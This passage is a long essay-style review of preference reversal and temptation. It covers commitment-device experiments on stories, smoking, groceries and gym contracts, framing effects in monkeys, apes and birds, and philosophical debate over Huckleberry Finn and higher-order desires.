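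The 4 units bring the model close to reflective inconsistency. If a pill made the hamburger no more tempting than the vegetarian dish without changing u, it would raise the value of the menu with both dishes from 6 to 10. Ruth would have a reason to take it even though it would not change what she eats. But the numbers don't show whether she condemns the craving or merely finds it annoying.

Three of the four axioms adapt the usual requirements of expected utility theory to menus. The new one, set betweenness, requires that if Ruth likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. It follows that only the most tempting dish on a menu matters. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that one can imagine other kinds of temptation, for instance if resisting five desserts is harder than resisting the best of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009),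 in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that the axiom excludes plausible forms of temptation. Guilt is one likely exception. A person might prefer the menu with only the hamburger to the menu with both, because she can't blame herself for eating a hamburger when there was nothing else.

### A story that most people did not want to read

Testing this theory is difficult because people who remove a temptation don't usually face it afterwards, so nobody can see whether they would have resisted. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, avoided this problem in a New York laboratory. Each of 120 participants wrote down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant chose the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone with a show of surprise. The participants then had to spend 45 minutes watching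 a four-digit number that changed every second. They were prompted five times for the last number and could earn $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story gave up payment for one of the five prompts.

Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, they got the free choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, the higher they had ranked a menu, the more likely they were to get it. This gave them a reason to rank honestly and left some people facing a temptation they had asked to avoid.

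The most common ranking, given by 43 people (36%), was no access first, free choice second and guaranteed access last. This pattern fits someone who expects to resist but would rather not have to. Toussaert also asked how much money people would give up, to a limit of 50 cents, or how much extra work they would do, to a limit of ten minutes, for a menu they preferred. When she reclassified everyone by those answers, the share with this pattern fell to 23%. Only 2.5% had the pattern of an overwhelming temptation, the only kind that standard models of present bias can explain.

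Their predictions matched their rankings. Only one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Twenty-seven of them ended up with the free choice, and only one of those read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had that choice. Resisting the story may also have made it harder to answer the prompts. Of all the participants with the free choice, 32% answered every prompt correctly, compared with 52% of those with no access, though the difference was only marginally significant after Toussaert allowed for people's rankings.

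These participants expected to resist the temptation, so they were paying to remove the desire rather than to stop themselves from acting on it. A higher-order preference against a desire would lead us to expect this. The stakes were tiny, though. The 43 would pay 14 cents on average to lose the option, and 18 of them would pay nothing. Another 34% of participants liked the free choice best. Also, few people are ashamed of being curious about a stranger's story. The experiment shows that some people will pay to avoid a distraction even when they expect to resist it, but it doesn't show whether they also disown the desire.

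### A bank account that only non-smokers get back

Cigarettes are a better test of whether people disown what they want. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with a bank in the Philippines whose staff found smokers on the street and offered some of them an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Most clients could have someone collect their deposits every week. After the six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their savings if they passed and gave the money to charity if they failed.

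Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 73% had said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives and 18% that they wanted to stop now. Eighty-three (11%) signed. The average client made a deposit every two weeks and built up about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as clients spent on cigarettes in six months.

The offer helped some people. Giné and colleagues assigned the study's 2,000 smokers to groups at random, and a year later, after all the deposits had been returned or lost, they gave everyone they could find a surprise test. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how one counts the people who took no test. Smokers who received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. Another group received pocket-sized pictures of things such as diseased lungs, which had no detectable effect.

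About two-thirds of the people who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. Of all those who signed, 74% had expected to stop smoking within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined the contract. Some may have understood the risk and wanted a strong push anyway, but others had probably overestimated their ability to quit. *When Commitment Fails* reports a similar problem among low-income savers who chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for missing a payment. Fifty-five per cent defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to the plan.

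Smokers outside the 11% who signed may also have sincerely wanted to change. They could have declined because they distrusted the bank, had no money to spare, or believed they could stop without help. Signing could also reflect motives other than a wish to stop. One man told an interviewer three years later that he had joined because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine. When the bank didn't send a weekly collector, only 4% signed, so part of the attraction may have been convenience or company.

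### Groceries ordered a week ahead

Both studies measured whether people wanted a temptation removed, but not whether those people were the ones whose rankings flip. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) measured both in the same 389 customers of grocery stores in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers signed up for free home deliveries without knowing that they were in an experiment. They put together an order from a list of 20 foods. A week later, the driver brought the order along with other foods, and unexpectedly let them swap up to four items. They could have ordered any of the resulting combinations a week earlier, so a swap reversed their choice.

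Forty-six per cent of participants made at least one swap. Their new selections had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Sadoff and colleagues tested and rejected the explanation that people with stable preferences made such swaps by chance alone.

For later deliveries, customers could choose in advance to have no swaps. If people whose rankings flip generally disapprove of the flip, they should be the keenest to prevent it. The reverse happened:

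| At the first delivery | Later chose to rule out swaps |
|---|---|
| Swapped something (46% of customers) | 44% |
| Swapped nothing (54%) | 60% |
| All customers | 53% |

Most of the people who ruled out swaps would not have made any, so the offer had no detectable effect on what customers ended up with.

Sadoff and colleagues suspect that the people with the greatest self-control problems are the least aware of them. That is plausible, but a customer who swaps her spinach for crisps and wants to be able to do so again may instead know that she tends to do this and not mind. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations, because she would choose to keep her options open in either case.

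There are also two explanations for the 60%. Some of these customers may resemble Toussaert's participants, who could resist but preferred not to have to. Others may have had no intention of swapping, so they gave up nothing by promising not to. Neither explanation makes a reversal over time a reliable sign of reflective inconsistency. In this study, the people who reversed volunteered for restraint, a possible sign of a disowned desire, less often than the people who didn't.

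### Contracts to exercise less

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) poses a more serious challenge. It reports a gym-attendance experiment with 1,248 people, in which the researchers offered contracts that penalised people for missing a target and paid them nothing extra for meeting it. Many people accepted contracts to go to the gym more often, and these contracts did increase exercise. But about half of the people who accepted them also accepted contracts to go *less* often.

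It is hard to think of a temptation that would explain this. A person who fears she will skip the gym has no use for a penalty on going. She might in principle want to hold herself to a narrow range of visits, but it seems unlikely that so many people do. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people's valuations of the contracts are noisy, so many accept one without a firm idea of what it is worth to them. They also found little association between taking a contract and either actual or perceived time inconsistency. Giving people information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. The usual theory predicts a rise, since only people who foresee their own lapses seek protection from them. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering these contracts made people worse off overall, and that a simple payment per visit would have achieved the same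 increase in exercise more efficiently.

This undermines any argument that infers a higher-order preference from a signature alone. It also casts doubt on the evidence from the 53% of grocery customers who ruled out swaps, because nobody offered them an opposite contract, such as a promise to swap at least one item. Demand for commitment also tends to vanish when people have to pay for it. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and others in which 59% of people wanted commitment when it was free, but almost none would pay 25 cents for it. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides, finds arguably little demand for commitment outside research and notes that behavioural economists invented most of the existing formal schemes.

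Toussaert's result holds up better because her design includes something like an opposite contract. If people had ranked the menus carelessly, the reverse of the self-control ranking (guaranteed access first, free choice second, no access last) should have been about as common as the self-control ranking itself. Forty-three people gave the self-control ranking and five gave the reverse, or 28 and five when she reclassified people by what they would pay. The predictions and behaviour of people with the self-control ranking also fit the self-control interpretation, which would not be expected if their rankings were noise.

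The smoking study has no such control, since the bank did not offer an account that punished people for giving up cigarettes. Its effect on smoking is secure enough because it rests on random assignment and a urine test. The meaning of the signatures is less certain, because ninety per cent of clients opened the account with the minimum of 50 pesos, about a dollar, which someone could easily hand over on a whim in the street. Continued deposits are harder to attribute to a whim. Clients who passed the six-month test had made 21 deposits on average, while those who failed had made seven. But a client who is sure of passing expects to get every peso back, so large deposits may partly reflect confidence.

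Paying to remove a temptation is therefore good evidence of a higher-order preference only if the person also turns down the opposite contract and has a realistic idea of what she would do without the restriction. The evidence is stronger if she has to give up something she won't get back. Toussaert came closest to checking all of this, but the temptation she studied was a story, which nobody much regrets wanting.

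### Does the earlier self have better standing?

Even a payment that meets these conditions reflects what the person wants at one time. Ruth pays in the morning, and at lunchtime she may resent it. Many economists side with her morning preference and treat her lunchtime choices as mistakes. Sadoff and colleagues point out that this practice is "simply tradition", and that the person making the later choice has interests too.

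The usual argument for favouring the earlier self is that it decides calmly, without a craving. In the £50 example, Ruth also prefers the £100 for longer than she prefers the £50. But her calm may not be a strong reason to favour her earlier choice. She uses the same formula with the same k every day, so she is no more patient in character on the first day than on the tenth. Waiting looks easy on the first day because it is a long way off. She may also misjudge how hungry she will be, or how much a cigarette would help on a bad afternoon. Her preference on day 20 isn't neutral either, because by then the wait is over and only the extra £50 remains.

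The economist Thomas Schelling raised a case in which the earlier self looks much less authoritative. A woman about to give birth asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the delivery, even if she begs for it. She is calm when she asks and in great pain when she begs. But many people would hesitate to say the doctor should ignore her begging, since she now knows what the pain is like and is the one who has to bear it.

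Strotz's model treats the selves like separate people, so a change is clearly an improvement only if all of them gain. Removing an option can never meet this standard, because the self who wanted it is worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this result by giving Ruth one set of preferences throughout. In their model, the craving is a burden to her, and removing the hamburger makes her unambiguously better off.

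Sadoff and colleagues instead calculated how much depends on the choice of standard. They estimated how customers valued different foods from their advance orders, from their choices at the door, and from the foods they never swapped. The typical customer who swapped lost about 5% of the value of the groceries when judged by the advance values, and gained about as much when judged by the values at the door. When the researchers used the foods that people never swapped as a tiebreaker, they found that half of those who swapped were worse off for it.

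The standard also matters for policy. If everyone had to order in advance with no swaps, about 15% of customers would be worse off by their advance values and about 30% by their values at the door. If the rule applied only to people whose swaps made them worse off by the tiebreaker, those figures would fall to 0.2% and 7%. But this narrower rule relies on estimates of which foods people value and doesn't account for which of their choices they endorse. More than half of the customers who had swapped something wanted to remain free to do it again.

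One way to find out whether a person's earlier and later selves disagree is to ask the later one. When temptation is overwhelming, Strotz's model and Gul and Pesendorfer's both predict that Ruth will avoid restaurants that serve hamburgers, but will eat a hamburger whenever she ends up in one. They differ on what she should think as she picks it up. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, she still wishes it had not been on the menu, so there is no later self to overrule. If Strotz is right, she is glad it was, and anyone who removed it would have put her morning preference ahead of her present one.

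## Animals that fall for framing

We could ask Ruth, as she picks up the hamburger, whether she wishes it had not been on the menu, but we can't ask a monkey, which may have no opinion about its own appetites. Frankfurt thought all nonhuman animals were wantons, creatures that have desires but don't care which desires they have. If he was right, and animals' rankings still reverse depending on how the options are presented, then preference reversal doesn't require a mind that judges its own desires.

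### Gains and losses without words

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos describe a colony of capuchin monkeys that learned to buy food from experimenters with tokens. When prices or budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases as economists would expect of rational consumers.

The monkeys were less sensible about how an offer was presented. One trader showed a monkey one piece of apple and, half the time, added a second piece after the monkey had paid. Another trader showed two pieces and, half the time, took one away. Both offered the same gamble, but the monkeys chose the first trader 71% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business*. This violates invariance, but it isn't a preference reversal, because the monkeys' ranking of the traders didn't change.

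The monkeys' preference reversed in a later experiment, which *The evolution of decision-making under risk* (Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos, 2011) presents as a test of framing. A safe trader always handed over two pieces of food. A risky trader handed over one piece or three, with equal probability. In one condition, both traders started by showing one piece, so the monkey always received at least what it had seen. In the other, both started by showing three, so it never received more than it had seen. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of research on risk-taking in animals, reports that the monkeys preferred the risky trader when both showed three pieces and, by a smaller margin, the safe trader when both showed one. Similarly, people gamble more often in the disease problem when the options are described by the number of deaths.

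Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, explains such flips by assuming that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit matters less than the one before. A simplified version is enough to explain the monkeys' choices. In this version, the reference point is the number of pieces shown, a gain of g pieces has a value of √g, and a loss of g pieces has a value of −√g.

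| Pieces shown first | Safe trader (always two) | Risky trader (one or three) |
|---|---|---|
| One | √1 = 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × √2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Three | −√1 = −1 | ½ × (−√2) + ½ × 0 ≈ −0.71 |

The safe trader scores higher in the first row, and the risky trader scores higher in the second. A monkey that chose this way would need an expectation and a sense of more and less, but it would not need a view about whether it should want the food.

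Birds can also acquire a reference point. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik accustomed starlings to getting either one pellet or seven for pecking a key. The starlings then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and one that gave two or six. Both keys offered a gain to birds used to one pellet and a loss to birds used to seven. The framing effect was comparable to the one in people.

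However, not every switch between gains and losses is a framing effect. *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* reports on two rhesus monkeys that preferred one token for certain to a 50% chance of two, but preferred to gamble when they could lose tokens. Winning a token and losing one are different outcomes, so a monkey can treat them differently without violating invariance.

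### Fruit or peanuts

Krupenye, Rosati and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exhibit human-like framing effects*, tested 40 apes, the largest nonhuman sample in such an experiment at the time. The apes chose between peanuts and fruit, which they preferred. In the gain condition, the experimenter showed one piece of fruit and added another half the time. In the loss condition, the experimenter showed two pieces and removed one half the time. The apes chose the fruit more often in the gain condition, and the effect was stronger in males.

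In a critical comment, *Framing the debate on human-like framing effects in bonobos and chimpanzees*, Kanngiesser and Woike (2016) point out that the fruit was also the risky option, so the apes took more risks with gains, whereas capuchins and starlings took more risks with losses. This objection is weaker than it looks because the capuchin traders framed both options, while only the fruit was framed in the ape experiment. By the formula above, the fruit is worth 0.5 in the gain condition and −0.5 in the loss condition. If the peanuts are worth the same in both, the apes should choose fruit more often in the gain condition, as they did.

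In a footnote to the same comment, Kanngiesser and Woike reanalysed the data and found that the apes tended to choose the fruit in the gain condition, though not quite significantly, and showed no clear preference in the loss condition. This is a stronger objection, because it means that although the presentation changed how often the apes chose fruit, there is no good evidence that it reversed their preference between fruit and peanuts.

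In *Human risky choice in a repeated-gambles procedure*, Silberberg, Parker and colleagues (2013) ran the capuchin experiment on people. Whether they were playing for sweets or nickels, people were close to indifferent between the safe and risky options in both conditions. Silberberg and colleagues concluded that the capuchin experiment does not reveal a process that monkeys and people share. *Nonhuman gamblers* suggests that adults may have found the repeated trading boring or embarrassing. The way people learn the odds also matters. Someone who reads about the disease knows the probabilities at once, while a capuchin has to learn them trade by trade, and Kanngiesser and Woike cite evidence that people who learn odds from experience can become risk-seeking for gains.

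Even if monkeys and people reverse their preferences for different reasons, the capuchins are still evidence that an animal that probably has no higher-order values can do so. But if the mechanisms differ, we can't infer that human reversals work without such values. Results from more colonies would also help, because primates' attitudes to risk vary a good deal between experiments. *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas' and orang-utans' economic decision-making* lists studies in which chimpanzees sought risk and others in which they avoided it, and describes the variety of designs as a major problem.

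### A third flower

Biologists have also tested whether an animal's ranking of two options depends on what else is available. Suppose a jay can take one raisin from near the mouth of a tube or two from further in. Adding a third option of two raisins even deeper in the tube shouldn't matter, because it offers the same amount of food as the second and is harder to reach. But a jay that judges each option against the others might now find the second more attractive.

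Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that both species violate the rule about irrelevant alternatives from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. When the researchers added a third option, the animals' relative preference between the original two changed. Many biologists had expected evolution to make animals immune to this effect, since an animal that forages badly leaves fewer offspring.

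Honeybees can also have circular preferences. In experiments by Shafir, bees chose between artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and a second feature, and some chose intransitively. Waite (2001), who describes these experiments in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, found intransitive choices in jays as well.

But relative preferences can shift without reversing. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), six hummingbirds chose their favourite option more often after a poorer third option became available, which no rule of rational choice allows, yet they ranked the three options in the same order throughout. Bateson (2002) found no overall evidence that starlings chose intransitively or that an added option made them choose an existing one more often, although the extra option did strengthen their relative preference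 for their favourite over their second choice.

Some context effects also have an innocent explanation. A bird that has been feeding on worse options may be hungrier, and hunger can be a good reason to choose differently, just as Ruth's broken boiler was a good reason to want £50 at once. In the wild, the range of options may also indicate what the animal will find next. Choices that violate economists' axioms can therefore help an animal survive, and biologists often distinguish this kind of rationality from the economists' kind.

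### Do animals judge their own desires?

If apes or monkeys have views about their own desires, their reversals are weaker evidence about whether reversal requires such views. Researchers disagree about how much animals know about their own mental states. Some monkeys, for instance, learn to skip a test when they are likely to fail it. They may notice that they are unsure, or they may have learned which tests go badly.

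Apes care about how their decisions turn out. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, Rosati and Hare (2013) observed emotional and motivational responses after the apes saw what they had won. But an ape can be upset at losing a gamble without objecting to its own taste for gambling. Even the monkey that notices its uncertainty is judging what it knows, not what it wants.

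The doubt is much smaller for simpler organisms. Morgan et al. (2012) list context-dependent decisions in mammals, birds, social insects and slime moulds. Slime moulds have no brain, and it would be hard to argue that they evaluate their own desires. Their choices resemble framing effects less than the capuchins' do, because adding an option changes what is available and not just how it is presented. Still, they make it hard to maintain that unstable rankings require a mind with higher-order values. No single species combines the closest match to a human reversal, found in capuchins, with the clearest absence of reflection, found in slime moulds.

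### Stanovich and the bees

Stanovich thinks people break the axioms of choice more often than bees do partly because human reflection makes rankings less stable. For example, John wants to smoke but wishes he didn't want to, and this conflict makes his preference for smoking more sensitive to context.

Stanovich gives no formula, but the mechanism might work like this. A cigarette is worth 5 to John and abstaining is worth 3. His disapproval of the craving lowers the cigarette's value by up to 4, depending on how much that disapproval is on his mind. In a bar it subtracts only 1, leaving the cigarette at 4, so he smokes. In his doctor's waiting room it subtracts 3, leaving the cigarette at 2, so he would rather abstain. A contented smoker has no disapproval to subtract and prefers the cigarette in both places. If bees don't judge their desires, they have none to subtract either.

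The comparison with bees is doubtful if taken literally. Shafir's bees broke axioms too, and none of these experiments gave bees and people matching tests, so they can't establish which species does worse. Stanovich could still be right that inner conflict unsettles people's preferences, even if he is wrong about the bees.

His evidence for that is *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009), which reports five experiments on choices between electronic gadgets, such as a key chain that records speech and a pen with a built-in radio. Participants studied eight or ten gadgets and then chose between every possible pair, in random order. Lee and colleagues counted intransitive cycles, in which a person chose the pen over the key chain, the key chain over a third gadget, and the third gadget over the pen. In each experiment they tried to make some participants rely more on their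 feelings. In one, they asked people to describe either two or ten occasions when trusting their feelings had led to the right decision. Ten occasions are harder to remember than two, so people asked for ten should trust their feelings less.

| Participants | Less reliance on feelings: average cycles | More reliance on feelings: average cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 534 online | Saw names: 4.6 | Saw pictures: 2.7 |
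| 75 students | Saw names: 1.4; saw names and pictures: 1.2 | Saw pictures: 0.4 |
| 88 students | Saw black-and-white pictures: 2.2 | Saw colour pictures: 1.1 |
| 208 online, half of whom saw names | Recalled ten occasions: 6.3 | Recalled two occasions: 3.7 |
| The other half, who saw pictures | Recalled ten occasions: 2.5 | Recalled two occasions: 2.3 |
| 40 students | Memorised three digits: 1.9 | Memorised ten digits: 0.7 |

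The last experiment assumes that people holding a long number in mind have less capacity to deliberate and so rely on their feelings. People were fairly consistent in every group. Someone choosing at random would produce about 14 cycles with eight gadgets (a quarter of the 56 possible sets of three would be circular by chance) and about 30 with ten. The differences between groups are all in the same direction, though several are only just statistically significant and the last experiment is small. Across the experiments, gadgets that other students rated as more exciting than useful were also less likely to be part of a cycle.

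Lee and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought adds noise to people's choices. This conclusion is too weak to establish Stanovich's claim, because people can think hard about their options without being in conflict over their desires. A person can compare gadgets at length by their batteries, their size and how often she would use them, without asking whether she ought to want one. Lee and colleagues never asked participants what they thought of their own desires, and probably few were ashamed of wanting a radio pen.

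Lee and colleagues also set out to measure random instability, whereas Stanovich's mechanism is supposed to make people more prone to context effects, which push choices in a particular direction. Participants were less consistent when they saw the gadgets' names instead of pictures, but their overall ranking of the gadgets didn't differ significantly between conditions in any experiment, whereas a framing effect would have favoured some gadgets over others.

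The experiments are still compatible with Stanovich's idea. Asking oneself whether to want a cigarette is a kind of deliberation, and if deliberation about gadgets adds noise, deliberation about desires may too. But a smoker who thinks the question through and firmly decides to stop may instead become harder to sway than one who never considered it.

The little evidence from people facing real temptations doesn't favour Stanovich. Among the grocery customers who ordered a week ahead, those who changed their orders at the door were less likely to ask for restraint afterwards than those who kept to them. If inner conflict were a main cause of reversals, we would expect the people who reversed to want restraint more, although a customer can be unhappy with her choices and still decline it. Conflict between levels may add to preference reversals, but reversals seem able to occur without such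 conflict. If John came to accept his smoking, his choices about cigarettes might become steadier, but his answer to the disease problem would probably still depend on its wording.

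## Huckleberry Finn and the authority of higher-order values

Most people who hear about Ruth's envy or John's craving agree with the judgement against it. But in a case from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, most readers side with the condemned desire. Bennett (1974) uses this case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* to examine conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles he deeply disapproves of.

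Huck, a boy from rural Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a runaway slave. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, it dawns on Huck that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, an old woman who never did him any harm. Jim then says that he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will steal the children if he can't buy them. Huck is horrified. He resolves to go ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". As he paddles off, pretending to scout ahead, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has now. Huck feels sick, but still thinks he has to go through with it. Two men hunting for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft sure that he has done wrong.

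Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor giving Jim up, and that he has only a feeling against it. It never occurs to Huck that friendship might have a claim on him, or that nobody can own a person. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), an early reply, concludes from this that sympathy's triumph over morality may be a good thing but is also a triumph of irrationality over reason.

Huck's conflict meets both tests for reflective inconsistency. First, it doesn't depend on a change of description. Jim's words weaken Huck's resolve, but the conflict persists, and back on the raft he reckons that he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up. Second, Huck disowns one side of the conflict. If δ is his sympathy for Jim, then S − δ is better than S by his own standards, because a boy without that sympathy would have done his duty. (Twain has Huck despise his weakness rather than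 wish the feeling away, but the wish follows naturally from the contempt.) If someone had offered him a pill like Ruth's in the canoe, he would have had every reason, as he saw it, to take it, and Jim would have gone back to slavery.

Huck tries to end the conflict by giving up morality altogether. Since he feels bad whichever way he acts, he decides that from now on he will do "whichever come handiest at the time". In Frankfurt's terms, he resolves to become a wanton. It doesn't quite work, because his conscience still bothers him many chapters later.

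### Why a desire about desires should count for more

In Frankfurt's hierarchy, Huck looks like the unwilling addict, acting on an impulse he wishes had not moved him. In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) objects that a second-order desire is still a desire, and asks what gives it special standing. If John wants a cigarette and also wants to abstain, a further wish not to want the cigarette gives him three competing desires instead of two. The third is about one of the others, but that doesn't explain why it should settle the conflict between them.

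Watson proposes that people have two sources of motivation. A person's values are their judgements about what is worth doing or having, the ones they would give in a calm and honest moment if asked what makes a life good. Other desires can move a person without any such judgement. In one of Watson's examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. However strong the urge, she sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value that her love outweighs.

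On this account, someone deciding what to do usually asks first which action is most worth taking, and only afterwards, if at all, which desires they would like to have. Huck likewise starts by asking whether he should give Jim up. He concludes that he should, and despises himself when he doesn't.

Watson's theory therefore explains better than Frankfurt's why Huck condemns himself, but it doesn't vindicate his sympathy, because Huck's values, in Watson's sense, are the principles of a slave society. The theory also has to keep valuing distinct from desiring. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if valuing something is just having a second-order desire for it, as David Lewis held, the two accounts no longer differ. Watson himself later admitted, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that people can fully embrace a course of action that they don't judge to be best.

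### What endorses the endorser?

Suppose John's wish to be rid of his craving has authority because he endorses it. His endorsement is another attitude, and it seems to need endorsing too. A third-order desire could support the second, a fourth the third, and so on. If John stops at the second level because he can't be bothered to go further, he is a wanton about his highest desire, with no view on whether he should have it.

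Appealing to values instead of desires doesn't obviously stop the regress. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that if Watson's values are rational, we should be able to give persuasive reasons for holding them and for putting them ahead of desire. Otherwise he has only moved the regress from one kind of attitude to another. Huck could give reasons for returning Jim to his owner, but they all rest on a rule about property that he has never questioned.

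Frankfurt first replied, in his 1971 essay, that a person can identify *decisively* with a desire. John's commitment to abstaining then "resounds" through all the higher levels at once, because he has decided that there are no further questions to ask about it. This sounds like a refusal to answer, since a question can remain open after someone has decided to stop asking it.

He gave a better reply in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), with an analogy from arithmetic. Someone adds up a column of figures and checks the total by adding it again. They could go on checking forever, but if they are confident that further checks would give the same total, stopping is not arbitrary. John can likewise stop reflecting once he is confident that more reflection would not change his mind. He is then wholehearted, meaning that he has no doubt about which desire he wants to act on, though he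 may still have the craving.

The weak point of the analogy is that a column of figures has a correct total, whatever the person adding it believes. Confidence is a good reason to stop because it usually means the person has found that total. Frankfurt offers no independent fact about what John should want, so John might be confident only because he isn't very curious.

Bennett's other two examples show that wholehearted commitment to a principle does not make it good. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards believed that God justly condemns people to eternal torment. He taught that the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sight because they would know that pity for the damned was not fitting. Bennett finds no sign that Edwards's sympathies got in the way, so his commitment appears to have been wholehearted. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told his SS generals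 that the hard and glorious thing was to have carried out the killing and still "remained decent fellows". He seems to have kept some human sympathy and treated it as a burden that his duty required him to bear, but he identified with his principles firmly enough to murder millions of people.

Frankfurt could accept all this, because he was trying to explain what makes a desire a person's own, not what makes it good. But saying that part of a person has authority can then mean either that it represents the person or that the person should follow it. Wholeheartedness could give Edwards's doctrine the first kind of authority without any of the second.

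### The whole self

Huck's conscience is not the only candidate for his real self. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call his case "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, as John does each time he smokes. In the inverse case, the judgement is mistaken and the person does the right thing by going against it. Such people seem to deserve praise, which is hard to explain if a person's real self consists of their reflective judgements. On that view, Huck's lie to the slave hunters would be something that happened to him by luck.

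Arpaly and Schroeder argue instead that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an action are integrated into the whole personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's affection for Jim is deep, and it matches the kindness he shows elsewhere. It conflicts with his belief that he should return runaway slaves, so it isn't perfectly integrated. But he took that belief from his neighbours without thinking about it, while his kindness shapes most of what he does. So although he disapproves of his lie, it expresses a large part of who he is.

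Later philosophers who developed the idea hold, according to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, that what a person truly cares about can reveal more about her as a moral agent than her misguided judgements do. That seems a fair description of Huck, but the theory needs a way to measure how deep a desire is. If a deep desire is one that is hard to lose, John's craving is among his deepest. His wish to stop may be deeper if depth instead means fitting with his other concerns, in which case the theory agrees with Frankfurt about him.

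The theory also has an uncomfortable consequence for Himmler, who suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor attributed to a lifelong psychic division. If inner conflict makes an action less fully a person's own, then Himmler's pity for his victims makes him slightly less to blame for murdering them than a killer who felt nothing. One could accept this, or argue that his principles ran so deep that the difference is negligible.

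Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck deserves praise. He may only be blameless for failing to see that he ought to help Jim, without deserving credit for helping him. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Huck vs. Jojo*, note that many philosophers have assumed what ordinary people think about such cases without checking. Even if Huck does deserve praise, the whole-self view assesses his action afterwards and can't tell him what to do at the time. In the canoe, he thought his sympathy was a deep fault, so he could hardly have reasoned that he should follow it because it was deeper than his principles.

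### Repairs at sea

Stanovich avoids the search for a final authority by borrowing the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a boat under repair at sea. The crew can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on. For Stanovich, a person's desires, values and judgements about those values are all planks. The smoker can use his wish for a long life to criticise his craving, and he can also use what he enjoys to criticise a wish he picked up from a health campaign.

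This removes the regress, because no level has to rest on a higher one. It also gives Huck an option he never considered, since he could rely on his sympathy for Jim to examine the rule that a person can be property. Bennett recommends much the same thing. He argues that people can live by principles and still control what those principles are, whereas Huck thinks he must either obey the morality he learned or have none. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. After watching a man choke on poison gas, Owen could no longer accept that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

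The danger is that the person may be standing on a rotten plank, judging their desires by a value that is itself bad. Stanovich worries in particular about ideas that spread well without benefiting the people who hold them. Such an idea can become a higher-order value as easily as a taste, and the person will then use it to condemn sound desires. Huck's belief about slavery is a clear example. If Edwards ever felt pity for the damned, he may have adjusted it to fit his doctrine. That would have made his feelings and principles agree, as Owen's change of heart did, and Neurath's image gives us no way to distinguish the two revisions. We prefer Owen's because we think he made the better choice about what to keep.

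People are less likely to rely on a bad belief or value if they check each one against several others. Huck's rule about property might fit what his neighbours believe, but it would fit poorly with his experience of Jim's loyalty and love for his children. Still, someone whose beliefs and values are mostly bad could run many such checks and find no conflict.

### Which part observers call real

People who side with Huck's sympathy may feel that it shows who he really is. Several experiments suggest that such impressions depend partly on the observer's own values.

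In Newman, Bloom and Knobe's (2014) first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a good one, or the reverse. They said whether each change came from the person's "true self", from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. They chose the true self more often when the person had changed for the better. In the second study, 201 participants rated changes that liberals and conservatives were likely to judge differently, and each group attributed changes more to the true self when they fitted its own values.

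Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. These are the average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how far a change came from the true self:

| Type of change | 414 liberals | 218 conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values, such as from sexist to egalitarian | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values, such as from atheist to religious | 4.89 | 6.63 |

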